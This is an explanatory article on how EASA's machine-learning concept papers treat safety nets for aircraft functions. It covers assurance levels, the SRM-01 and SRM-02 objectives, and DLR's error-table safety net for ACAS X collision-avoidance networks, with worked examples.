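# Safety nets for machine-learning functions in aircraft and the EASA objectives they are meant to satisfy

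## How aircraft software is certified and why learned functions are difficult

In an aircraft that uses machine learning, a safety net is a layer that checks or overrides a learned function so that its errors do not reach the crew or the controls. A learned function is software whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers choose a general form for the software, usually a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights), and a training program adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, has published objectives for such functions, and researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed one kind of safety net to meet many of them. Both the objectives and the proposal build on the way ordinary aircraft software is already certified.

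### Assurance levels and the chain from requirement to test

A safety assessment starts from failure conditions, the ways a function can stop working or work wrongly. Engineers grade each condition by the severity of its effect, and the grade determines how rare it must be. The usual probability limits for large aeroplanes come from AMC 25.1309, EASA's guidance on system safety. Guidance for light aircraft is more lenient.

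| Severity | Typical effect | Usual ceiling per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, much higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin | 1 in 1,000 (for reference) | D |
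| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The letter is the development assurance level (DAL), which is used because the probability column does not suit software. Hardware fails at random at a rate engineers can estimate, but a software error causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Testing cannot establish a rate either, since a billion hours of flight is about 114,000 years. Safety analysts therefore do not assign reliability figures to software, as EASA explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. They rely on disciplined development to reduce the risk of an error to an acceptable level. The development requirements increase with the severity of a failure, so DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. Each piece of software or hardware, called an "item", has its own level, the IDAL.

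Much of aircraft software certification consists of tracing requirements through to code and tests. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe how the standards divide the work: ARP4754 covers development of the whole system, ARP4761 its safety assessment, DO-178 the software and DO-254 the hardware. Under DO-178C, the developer refines the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones detailed enough to code from directly. The developer must be able to trace each low-level requirement to source code, and all source code back to those requirements. Testers write test cases from the requirements and measure how much of the code they exercise. At level C the tests must reach every statement, at level B both outcomes of every decision, and at level A they must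 also show that each condition inside a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

A requirement might be that a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes one line with two conditions. A tester tries 499 and 501 feet, each with the gear up and down, and a reviewer can easily see that the line meets the requirement and does nothing else.

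Suppose an engineer instead trains a network to do the same job from recorded approaches. With three hidden layers (the ones between input and output) of 100 units each, the network has more than 20,000 weights, and nobody can identify one that represents 500 feet. The surrounding code is a loop of multiplications and additions, which can be traced to a requirement to multiply and add. A single test input runs nearly all of this code, so testing can reach 100% coverage even if the warning would fail to sound at 430 feet.

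Some learned functions are harder to certify than others. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that fitted selected learned functions, such as a classifier for runway signs, into conventional processes up to level C. Above that level, according to the paper, standard verification methods are not enough.

### EASA's concept papers

EASA has so far responded with a series of concept papers that set out the objectives it anticipates for approving AI in aviation. The first, in December 2021, covered machine learning that assists a human. Issue 02, dated March 2024, added systems that work alongside a human (EASA, 2024). In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and more autonomous systems, and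 it renumbers the objectives. Christensen and colleagues use Issue 02's numbering because the newer text may still change.

None of this material is law. An objective is a numbered statement of what an applicant should show, and many objectives come with an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), which is EASA's suggestion of how to show it. EASA describes the material as neither definitive nor detailed guidance and says it does not guarantee that following it will lead to approval. EASA can still bring the material into a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a formal record of a certification issue and how the parties settle it. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that the first two papers were already in use in certification projects through special conditions, which are binding requirements for one design where the general rules do not cover a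 novel feature.

EASA is preparing general rules for AI. In November 2025, it opened a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI, as reported in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). That proposal is a generic framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* described a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would incorporate the framework into the regulations for each branch of aviation. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) presented the 2025 proposal and Proposed Issue 03 as parts of its approach.

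Issue 02 arranges its objectives in four building blocks:

- The AI trustworthiness analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Every applicant does this in full; the depth of the other three blocks varies with how critical the application is and how much authority it has.
- AI assurance covers the development of the learned part, the explanations that developers and accident investigators need, and the recording of data in service.
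- Human factors for AI covers what the pilot or controller needs: timely explanations, a clear division of tasks, and ways to catch and recover from errors.
- AI safety risk mitigation deals with what is left over. EASA accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to satisfy every objective in AI assurance and human factors, and this block, with its objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, addresses the remaining risk.

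EASA also sorts applications into three AI levels by who decides and who acts. At Level 1 the human does both, and the system extends what the human can perceive or analyse (1A) or helps the human choose an action (1B). At Level 2 the system may select and carry out actions, while the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. The division of tasks follows a predefined pattern at 2A, whereas the human and system can change it in real time at 2B. At Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover, the system has its own authority, with a human as a safeguard (3A) or no human involved (3B).

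A function with a low AI level can still be dangerous, because the AI level measures the system's authority, while the DAL measures the harm a failure could do. A system that advises a pilot to turn but leaves the turn to the pilot fits the description of Level 1, yet wrong advice could still lead to a collision. EASA says that for now it will accept only applications whose learned parts contain no items at IDAL A or B.

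### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance, the central part of AI assurance, is the set of planned activities meant to show that errors in data, training and implementation have been found and corrected. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the developer must build and verify both the trained model and the inference model, which is the trained model as implemented on the aircraft's hardware.

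1. **Requirements.** The applicant captures and validates what the AI/ML constituent must do. The constituent is the part of the system that contains the model, together with the conventional items that prepare its inputs and process its outputs.
2. **Data management.** The applicant collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides it into training, validation and test sets. In safety-related applications the test set should share no data point with the other two.
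3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the applicant describes the form of the model and sets the learning algorithm, the measures of performance and their acceptable values. EASA also asks here for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far errors in service may differ from those measured in development.
4. **Training.** The learning algorithm adjusts the weights on the training set. The validation set serves to compare candidates, and the cycle repeats until one performs well enough.
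5. **Learning process verification.** The applicant runs the trained model on the test set, checks it against its requirements, and examines its stability under small disturbances such as sensor noise and its robustness in adverse conditions.
6. **Implementation.** Engineers freeze the model, remove what only training needed, convert the rest for the target hardware and develop it into software or hardware items under conventional rules.
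7. **Inference model verification and integration.** The applicant shows that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, repeats the checks on performance, stability and robustness, and tests the constituent on its real platform and with its real sensors.
8. **Closing checks.** The applicant confirms that the data sets covered the intended conditions and that no verification activity is missing, then verifies the constituent's requirements in the complete system by conventional methods.

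Most of the new work concerns data, so "the intended conditions" need a much tighter definition than a flight manual would give. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain, and those for the AI/ML constituent the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is detailed enough to decide which data to collect and to recognise in flight the kinds of input the designers did not plan for. The ODD of a camera that looks for runways may need limits on brightness, contrast and vibration blur, though none of these appears at system level. The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, for instance in the weather it allows, and in exceptional cases wider in one or two parameters. Car makers, as Werner and colleagues point out, use "ODD" for the whole system's operating conditions, so the term often causes confusion between engineers from the two industries.

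The applicant then feeds the measured performance back into the safety assessment, where EASA departs from its treatment of ordinary software. If the assessment needs numbers, EASA expects the applicant to use the test results to estimate conservatively how often the constituent will fail. EASA acknowledges that such probabilities are difficult to relate to a safety analysis.

### ACAS X and its reference tables

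DLR's work concerns a function for which, unusually, a complete list of right answers exists before training begins. ACAS X is a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS II, which now gives airline pilots instructions to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. One member, ACAS Xa, gives vertical advisories and is meant to replace TCAS II directly. Another, ACAS Xu, adds horizontal advisories and is meant for uncrewed aircraft.

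The designers did not write the avoidance rules by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description in which the situation changes partly through the chosen action and partly by chance, and had a computer work out in advance how good each advisory would be in each situation. The result is a very large lookup table. For a state *s* (where the other aircraft is, how the two are moving, which advisory is already in force) and an advisory *a*, the table holds a score *Q(s, a)*. In flight the system finds the current state and issues the permitted advisory with the highest score:

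advisory = argmax over *a* of *Q(s, a)*

Suppose another aircraft is 6,000 feet ahead and a little to the left, 20 seconds from closest approach, with no advisory yet in force. The table entry for that state might contain these invented scores: −4 for "clear of conflict", −6 for a weak left turn, −1 for a weak right, −7 for a strong left and −2 for a strong right. The system advises a weak right turn because it has the highest score. A real encounter nearly always falls between the listed states, so when the system uses the original tables, it interpolates between the scores of the neighbouring entries.

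Those five advisories belong to HCAS, a simplified open-source system for horizontal avoidance that Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer published along with a vertical counterpart, VCAS. Most of the research uses these two systems. HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Each of its grids covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, or 53,792 states. It has 40 grids, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories, for a total of about 2.15 million states. VCAS has nine advisories and nine grids of 4,053,465 states each, for a total of about 36.5 million. For either system, "reference table" means the complete original table, which serves as the specification.

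The full ACAS X is far larger. Christensen and colleagues put the raw output of the computation at hundreds of gigabytes. A horizontal table thinned by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB, while recent versions of one widely used flight management computer have 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores, since a few tens of thousands of weights take up much less memory than millions of entries. However, the output of a network trained this way matches the table in most states but not all, and a wrong output can turn an aircraft towards the traffic it should avoid.

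### Three meanings of "safety net"

The term "safety net" was used in air traffic management before any of this work. There it means a warning that gives humans a last chance to prevent an accident after the normal means of keeping aircraft apart, or clear of the ground, have failed. For example, a controller's screen flashes when two tracks converge, or a cockpit voice warns of rising terrain. ACAS X is a safety net in this sense, regardless of the technology it uses.

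The kind of safety net that fits EASA's safety risk mitigation is a monitor with a conventional backup, here called a monitored safety net. The monitor checks the learned function's inputs, outputs or confidence estimate against preset limits while the function runs. If a check fails, the system switches to the backup, a simpler function that engineers developed by traditional methods. The safety net can respond to a problem that nobody foresaw in detail, provided the problem affects a quantity the monitor measures.

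DLR's version, the table-based safety net, follows a 2021 proposal by Mathieu Damour and colleagues for ACAS Xu. Before take-off, engineers compare the network with the reference table at every listed state. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct advisory in a second, smaller table, the error table. In flight, the system matches the current encounter to a listed state and checks whether that state is in the error table. If it is, the pilot receives the stored advisory; otherwise, the pilot receives the network's. The lookup does not detect faults as they occur. If a faulty sensor reports the other aircraft at twice its true distance, the system returns the advisory that would be correct for the false distance.

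## What EASA asks of a safety net

EASA's position on safety nets fills about two of the 283 pages of Issue 02. Section C.5 has two objectives. Under SRM-01, the applicant decides whether a learned function needs an extra layer of protection, and under SRM-02 the applicant provides it. EASA names only one architecture for that layer, the monitored safety net, in which a monitor switches to a conventional backup.

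### Partial coverage and residual risk

EASA expects that for some applications it will be impractical to fully cover every objective for learning assurance and explainability. Explainability concerns what developers, accident investigators and crew can find out about how a model reached its output. Tests might show, for example, that a model tolerates sensor noise in clear weather, while nobody has enough data to show the same in rain. The danger that remains because of the missing evidence is the residual risk. EASA says that mitigation "may" accommodate this risk, so a safety net does not automatically make up for the missing evidence.

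One reason for this position is that learned models are opaque. In Issue 01, EASA listed the residual risk in the "AI black box" among the main challenges of machine learning. It described "black box" as a typical criticism of models whose complexity makes them look unverifiable, unlike software built from written rules. The criticism is hardest to answer when the inputs are images. A camera that delivers a million grey pixels, each with 256 possible values, can produce 256^1,000,000 different images. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of them, and a reviewer cannot infer from the network's weights that it handles the rest equally well. A monitor avoids part of the problem because it checks only the inputs and outputs that occur in flight, and it can reject an output without an explanation of why the model produced it.

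EASA also notes that AI is new to aviation, and it wants precautions that reduce the risk to occupants, third parties and critical infrastructure until operators have gained experience in service. A standard statistical rule shows how long this could take. If a system runs for *N* hours without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* per hour, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand hours without a dangerous failure therefore support a claim of only about one failure in 3,300 hours. To support the usual limit for a major failure, one in 100,000 hours, the system would need about 300,000 such hours, or three years for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year. The rule assumes that the model and its operating conditions stay the same, so a developer who retrains the model would have to argue that the earlier hours still count.

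These two reasons differ in what they imply about how long an aircraft should carry a safety net. Service experience accumulates, and EASA separately asks organisations to assess safety continuously from data recorded in operation, but a network is no easier to interpret after 300,000 hours than on its first flight. Section C.5 has no test for when an operator could remove a safety net.

### SRM-01: deciding whether to add protection

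The applicant makes this decision once the activities under all the other building blocks are defined. By then the applicant knows what evidence the project is meant to produce but may not yet have the results. If a gap appeared only in testing, the applicant would presumably have to revisit the decision, though EASA does not discuss this case.

EASA lists five considerations:

- how far the applicant covers the explainability objectives;
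- how far the applicant covers the learning-assurance objectives;
- any relevant experience in service;
- the AI level, since a system with more authority is more likely to need mitigation;
- the criticality of the AI/ML constituent, since a constituent with a larger part in critical functions is also more likely to need it.

The same gap in evidence can therefore lead to different decisions. The use cases in Issue 02 include a system that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot and another that taxis an aircraft automatically. Suppose neither developer can fully show how its model behaves with unusual inputs. A pilot who receives a wrong frequency will usually notice when nobody answers. A taxiing aircraft that misjudges a turn may leave the pavement before anyone can stop it, so the developer of the taxiing system has a much stronger reason to add a safety net.

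EASA also tells applicants to look again at analyses that are only qualitative. An expert's opinion that a data set represents real operations is weaker evidence than a measured comparison between the data and recorded flights, even if the applicant has marked the objective as covered in both cases. The mitigation should then be proportional to "the residual risk/unknown". Because this includes the unknown, an applicant cannot justify a weak safety net merely by saying that nobody has yet observed a failure.

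EASA does not weight the five considerations or set a threshold at which coverage becomes sufficient. Two applicants with the same evidence could reach opposite conclusions, and each would have to defend its own to EASA within its project. A single threshold would be hard to write because the concept paper covers applications ranging from corrosion inspection to air traffic control. But applicants have little guidance early in a project on whether they will need a safety net, beyond knowing whether each consideration makes that more or less likely.

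### SRM-02: providing it

If the applicant finds under SRM-01 that mitigation is needed, it must establish that mitigation. EASA's main suggestion is the monitored safety net. After the monitor rejects an output, and before the switch to the backup, EASA calls for "passivation" of the system, which means that its output can no longer affect the aircraft or the crew. EASA adds that, where relevant, the user may have a switch to turn off the learned function and avoid being distracted by wrong outputs.

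Both suggestions are anticipated means of compliance, so an applicant may propose something else. EASA also mentions "licensing" an AI-based agent as a more distant possibility in its introduction to the subject, citing two 2019 publications, but does not include it among the means for SRM-02.

Some of the monitoring would be necessary even without SRM-02. The explainability objectives in Issue 01 already require monitoring to confirm that the system's inputs stay within the limits for which the developer has guaranteed performance, and that its outputs stay within specified performance limits. Under those objectives, the system reports a deviation and the user responds by following a procedure learned in training. EASA's suggestion under SRM-02 adds an automatic response and a backup, which help most when the user has too little time to read a warning, decide whether to believe it and act.

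A safety net can itself fail. The monitor may miss a wrong output, or it may reject a correct one and leave the crew with an inferior backup. The backup may also not be ready when it is needed. EASA therefore asks the applicant to evaluate the mitigation in the safety assessment and, if necessary, to define and verify safety requirements for it. EASA says these may include independence requirements, so that a fault in the AI/ML constituent does not also disable the safety net, and leaves the degree of independence to the safety assessment.

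The crew also has to understand the handover, and Issue 02 has separate objectives for failure management. Under HF-31, the system should be able to diagnose a failure and present the relevant information to the user. The suggested means include explaining what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. Visual and sound alerts should fit the design philosophy of the rest of the cockpit. Under HF-32, the system should propose a solution, such as a backup system or a manual procedure. A monitor that compares a number with a limit can report that the output was out of range, but usually not why. An applicant who adds a safety net because the model is hard to explain may therefore have trouble providing the explanation suggested under HF-31.

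EASA says the mitigations are intended to minimise the probability that the AI/ML constituent will produce unintended or unexplainable outputs. Its own example, a monitor and backup, does not quite fit this purpose. A monitor placed after the constituent reduces the probability that errors reach the crew or the controls, but the model makes just as many errors as before. Because this is EASA's leading example, the sensible reading is that mitigation should protect the system as a whole, even if the model itself is no better.

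### From a gap in robustness to a set of requirements

An invented example shows how the two objectives work together. A company has trained a network to estimate, from a camera image, how far a regional aircraft is to the left or right of the runway centreline during an approach. The pilot sees the estimate on a display and steers the aircraft, which makes this a Level 1 system. The estimate should be within 2 metres of the true value. An error of 15 metres would guide the aircraft to the edge of a runway 30 metres wide. The safety assessment classes such an error as major because the pilot should see the runway before touchdown and can still go around.

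Under Objective DM-11 in Issue 01, the applicant should confirm that the model has reached the expected guarantees of generalisation and robustness. The company can do so for most conditions, but it has only 300 recorded approaches with a low sun reflecting off a wet runway. In two of them the estimate was wrong by more than 15 metres, and the engineers cannot work out why.

Two errors in 300 approaches is 0.7%, but with so few approaches the true rate could be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence. If one approach in 50 happens in these conditions, the company has to allow for a dangerous error in about one approach in 2,400. At one approach per flight hour, that rate is 42 times the ceiling for a major failure.

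Instead of adding a safety net, the company could improve the model and test it again, but it would need about 6,000 approaches in the same rare conditions without a dangerous error. It could also exclude low sun on wet runways from the operational design domain. Pilots would then lose the function when they might want it most, and the system would still need a reliable way to recognise the excluded conditions in flight.

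Under SRM-01, the company therefore records that it has covered robustness only partly, cannot explain the two errors and has no in-service experience. The low AI level makes mitigation less necessary, but the gap is large enough that it is still needed. To reduce the rate by a factor of 42, the safety net must miss no more than one in 42 dangerous errors, which means catching about 98% of them.

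For the backup, the company chooses a satellite navigation receiver combined with a stored map of the runway. This gives the aircraft's offset to within 6 metres, which is too coarse for the intended function but good enough to expose a large error. Under SRM-02, the company writes the following requirements:

- The monitor compares the two offsets continuously and rejects the camera's estimate within one second if they differ by more than 8 metres.
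- After a rejection, the system removes the camera's estimate from the display and shows the satellite offset, clearly labelled as less precise.
- An alert tells the pilot which guidance has failed, and the pilot changes to a procedure that requires an earlier sight of the runway.
- If the satellite signal is lost, the system withdraws the camera's estimate as well, because the monitor has nothing to compare it with.
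- The receiver and monitor share no sensor, processor or power supply with the network.

The limit of 8 metres is the sum of the two accuracies, 2 metres for the camera and 6 metres for the receiver. When both sources are working properly, they differ by at most 8 metres, so the monitor raises no false alarms. When the camera is wrong by 15 metres and the receiver is within its 6 metres, they differ by at least 9 metres, and the monitor always reacts. The monitor can miss smaller camera errors. If the camera is wrong by 14 metres and the receiver by 6 metres in the same direction, the difference is only 8 metres and the error reaches the pilot. The company must show in the safety assessment that errors of this size are tolerable.

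The 98% is credible only if the backup is independent of the network. The figure covers only approaches in which the network fails, so it depends on how well the receiver works in those approaches, not on average. Glare does not affect satellite signals. A second camera might have been more precise, but the same glare could have misled it at the same moment. A less obvious dependence could arise in development. If the engineers used the stored runway map to label the training images, an error in the map would shift the network's estimate and the backup's offset by the same amount, and the monitor would detect no disagreement.

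The engineers can verify this safety net by conventional methods. They can replay the two bad approaches, inject errors of 15 metres on either side and interrupt the satellite signal, then check the response against each requirement. The safety net does not supply the missing evidence about the network, so DM-11 remains partly covered. The company argues to EASA that the remaining risk is now acceptable.

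### What mitigation may not replace

EASA allows mitigation only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. An applicant may not use it to make up for incomplete work under the trustworthiness analysis, such as the safety assessment, information security or ethics. EASA does not explain the restriction, but the runway case suggests several reasons for it.

The safety assessment determines what the safety net has to achieve. It produced the classification as major, the factor of 42 and the judgement that a 14-metre error is tolerable. A company that skipped the assessment could install a monitor but could not tell whether catching 98% of dangerous errors was enough. SRM-02 also requires the monitor's own failures to be evaluated, and the company would have no assessment in which to do that.

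A safety net can weaken information security. For example, someone near the airport could transmit false satellite signals that shift the calculated position by 20 metres. The camera's estimate would be correct, but the monitor would detect a large difference, reject the camera's estimate and give the pilot the false offset. The monitor cannot distinguish an attack on the satellite reference from an error by the network. A security assessment should identify this weakness and lead to a different backup or to protection for the receiver.

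Ethics objectives often concern matters that output monitors do not measure. Issue 01, for example, asks applicants to comply with data protection law. If a system unlawfully records pilots' faces to estimate how tired they are, a backup that corrects wrong estimates does not make the recording lawful.

It is less clear whether a safety net can make up for unmet human-factors objectives. Issue 01 had separate building blocks for learning assurance and explainability. EASA later moved the explanations meant for pilots and controllers into a new human-factors block, together with objectives on teamwork and user error, but it still describes mitigation as "solely" for gaps in the two original blocks. On a literal reading, an applicant could use a safety net to offset an incomplete explanation to the pilot, but not to excuse a failure to meet HF-28, the objective that a system tolerate users'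 errors.

### The wording since 2021

The two objectives have hardly changed since EASA first published them in Issue 01, in December 2021. That issue already included all five considerations, the monitor with a traditional backup, the off switch and the restriction on what mitigation may replace.

In Proposed Issue 02, published on 24 February 2023, EASA (2023) replaced "cybersecurity" with "information security" in the restriction and referred to licensing an "AI-based agent" instead of "an AI". The final Issue 02 spells out the abbreviation SRM. None of these edits changes what an applicant has to do, so any comments EASA received on this part of the draft led to no substantive change.

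EASA wrote the mitigation text for Level 1 and kept it when Issue 02 added Level 2, where the system may act by itself, although the rest of the concept paper changed a good deal more. This creates a difficulty with the off switch, whose stated purpose is to spare the user distraction. That is a reasonable aim for a display that gives bad advice, but if a system is steering the aircraft, a wrong output does more than distract, and a user who turns the system off must be ready to take over at once. EASA's only adjustment for this is a general statement that mitigation is more likely to be necessary at higher AI levels.

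Issue 02 is also the starting point for binding rules, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task. The first result was NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that the framework would at first limit how critical an AI system may be and would prevent safety-related systems from learning in service. The ban on learning in service would let the designer of a safety net set the monitor's limits without allowing for changes to the model after certification.

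EASA's public descriptions of the proposal do not make clear whether it keeps SRM-01 and SRM-02 as separate requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal gives guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA's September 2026 conference paper presents the agency's framework under four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. Safety risk mitigation is not among them, although human oversight includes alerting, override and recovery. This is weak evidence that EASA has dropped the objectives, because a short paper for other authorities may leave out a building block.

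It is also unclear what Proposed Issue 03 requires. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's foreword and introduction, describes safety risk mitigation as the block that manages the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. Advanced automation is EASA's name for Level 3, which the draft adds to the guidance. The essay also describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would replace a watchful human. Both descriptions are a commentator's paraphrases of the opening chapters, so they do not establish what the objectives require or whether EASA has limited them to Level 3.

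Such a limit would greatly affect the designs discussed here. Under Issue 02, the developer of a Level 1 collision-avoidance adviser can acknowledge a gap in learning assurance and propose a safety net to deal with the remaining risk. If EASA reserved the block for Level 3, that developer would have to close the gap, narrow the operational design domain or justify the safety net under another part of the guidance, most likely the safety assessment.

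The consultation on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026. In the conference paper a month later, EASA still listed Issue 03 as a proposal and NPA 2025-07 as its only proposed rules on AI. The paper doesn't mention the second proposal planned for 2026 or any published response to the comments on Issue 03.

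## The case for storing a correction for every known error

A monitor with a conventional backup is useful when engineers do not know where a learned function goes wrong. For ACAS X, they can find out by comparing the network with the reference table before installation. The table-based safety net relies on this comparison.

### Why a high average is not enough

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) first made the proposal in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They wanted to compress the ACAS Xu tables while keeping the system certifiable and no less safe. They trained several networks and measured the agreement rate, the share of states in which the network and the table give the same advisory. The rate fell as the other aircraft came closer.

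An overall average largely hides this weakness. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the advisories in the table are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that answer would score 95% there without preventing any collisions. Within 5,000 feet, only 15% are "clear of conflict", while 38% are "strong left" and 36% "strong right". Close encounters are also harder to learn. The ACAS Xu tables assign each advisory a cost, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest cost. Within 5,000 feet, some costs jump from 0 to 15,000, which is harder for a small network to reproduce than a gradual change. At very short range, the costs of the advisories are nearly equal, so a slight error can change which one is lowest.

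*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which tests a different way to shrink the tables, also found that its networks were least reliable where the correct advisory was to manoeuvre. It concludes that average accuracy is not enough to judge the networks, and adds that the stored pieces of a safety net use up some of the memory saved.

Another option is to prove properties of the network mathematically. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for this purpose and applied it to 45 networks that replace a table of more than 2 GB with less than 3 MB. The solver proved ten properties of the early ACAS Xu networks, each about how they score advisories in some region of the input space. Damour and colleagues argue that such properties are not enough for certification, because they have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard and leave most of the network's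 behaviour unspecified. Since the tables are part of that standard, Damour and colleagues used them as the requirement. A network meets it only if it gives the table's advisory everywhere.

### The construction and its proof

In DLR's version, engineers build the error table before the system enters service:

1. They list every state on the grid.
2. They run the network on each state and take the advisory with the highest output.
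3. They look up the same state in the reference table.
4. If the two advisories differ, they store the state and the reference advisory in the error table. If the advisories agree, they store nothing.

These steps make up the exhaustive sweep. In flight, the system converts its measurements to the nearest listed state and looks that state up in the error table. If it finds an entry, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

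The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let *R(s)* be the reference advisory for a state *s*, *N(s)* the network's advisory, and *E* the set of states in the error table. The combined system issues the advisory *H(s)*:

*H(s)* = *R(s)* if *s* is in *E*; otherwise *H(s)* = *N(s)*

The combination agrees with the reference table at every state *s* on the grid. If *s* is in *E*, the system issues *R(s)* by definition. If *s* is not in *E*, the sweep found that *N(s)* = *R(s)*, so the system again issues *R(s)*.

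The proof holds only if the sweep covered every state, the search finds every stored entry, and the network gives the same advisory in the aircraft as it did during the sweep. A different processor may round numbers differently, which can change the advisory when the two highest outputs are almost equal. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the sweep with the final software on the aircraft's hardware, or show in some other way that the advisories are identical.

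In an invented example of the method, the other aircraft is to the left or right at one of five distances, which gives ten states. The system can advise a left turn, a right turn or neither ("clear").

| Other aircraft | Reference table | Network | Error table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 1,000 ft | Turn right | Turn right | – |
| Left, 2,000 ft | Turn right | Turn right | – |
| Left, 3,000 ft | Turn right | Clear | Turn right |
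| Left, 4,000 ft | Clear | Clear | – |
| Left, 5,000 ft | Clear | Clear | – |
| Right, 1,000 ft | Turn left | Turn left | – |
| Right, 2,000 ft | Turn left | Turn right | Turn left |
| Right, 3,000 ft | Turn left | Turn left | – |
| Right, 4,000 ft | Clear | Turn left | Clear |
| Right, 5,000 ft | Clear | Clear | – |

The network is right in seven out of ten states. Its errors are a missed warning, a turn towards the other aircraft and a needless turn. The sweep records them all the same way, so nobody has to judge which errors are dangerous enough to correct.

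Suppose the sensors place another aircraft to the right at 2,140 feet. The nearest listed state is "Right, 2,000 ft". The error table has an entry for that state, so the system advises a left turn without running the network, which would have turned the aircraft towards the traffic. In another encounter, the traffic is to the left at 1,050 feet. The error table has no entry for "Left, 1,000 ft", so the system runs the network, which advises a right turn, as it did in the sweep.

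EASA normally wants separate test data, because a model that has memorised its examples may fail on new ones. Christensen and colleagues instead use the entire reference table for training, validation and testing. They argue that the network should memorise the table because the system will never receive a state outside it. Damour and colleagues had done the same in 2021 and described overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) as something to encourage in this case.

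### Checking boxes instead of points

The network in the original French design receives the measured values directly, without rounding them to the nearest grid point, so Damour and colleagues had to check its behaviour between the table's entries as well. They divided the input space into boxes whose boundaries are the values listed in the table. For each box, they compared the advisories the network can produce anywhere inside it with those the table allows there, based on the entries at the box's corners.

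A box passes if every advisory in the network's set is also in the table's set. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. If it gives "strong left" at some corners and "weak left" at others, the network may output either anywhere inside. The table gave a single advisory for 87% of the boxes, so in most boxes only one output was acceptable.

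No computer can try every point in a box, because there are infinitely many. The first tool used, DeepPoly, calculates limits on what the network can output for a whole range of inputs. These limits are slightly too wide. If every output within them is acceptable, the box certainly passes; if not, the result is "unknown", since the unacceptable outputs may never occur. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then checked the unknown boxes. DeepPoly took about a quarter of an hour per network and the exact solvers between 48 and 63 hours. The hard boxes were mostly those in which the table orders a manoeuvre.

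The safety net stores the boundaries of each box that failed and the corresponding extract of the original table. In flight, a check module works out which box the aircraft is in and chooses between the network and the extract. Pagetti (2023), a co-author, described the safety net in a talk as a backup for cases in which the networks do not replicate the table well.

The proof covers a small part of the full input space, which has about 36.8 billion boxes in five dimensions. To make the problem manageable, the paper fixes the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second, the other aircraft's speed at 414, and the time variable at zero. The paper defines that variable as the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, whereas Christensen and colleagues describe it as the time to closest approach. These restrictions leave 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. Solving the full problem at the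 same rate would take one machine more than 600 years, though many machines could share the work.

The stated reason for fixing the speeds is that they are usually the worst case and that the advisories for slower aircraft are similar. This is reasonable for testing an idea, but similarity is not enough for a safety net meant to guarantee exact agreement. The result therefore applies only to the speeds and the time value that were checked.

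Christensen and colleagues report that, in this restricted setting, the networks agreed with the table in 95.4% of cases when all hidden layers had the same width and in 95.8% when the layers narrowed towards the output. Their memory figures are less clear. They give 122 MB and 218 MB for the two sets of networks, and 162 kB and 39 kB for the stored extracts. But one network of the equal-width design in the 2021 paper, with six hidden layers of 50 units, has about 13,300 parameters. At four bytes each, these take up 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold some 2,300 such networks. *Reluplex* gives a figure of under 3 MB for 45 networks, which fits that design much better. The stored extracts are evidently small, but the network sizes are not a sound basis for comparison with later work.

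### An argument for the certification authority

Even a correct proof has to fit into a larger argument that an authority can review. Damour and colleagues wrote their argument as an assurance case, which links a claim about a system to the evidence for it in a structured way. Its roughly 120 elements include claims, evidence, explanations of why the evidence supports the claims, and "defeaters", which are circumstances in which a conclusion may not hold.

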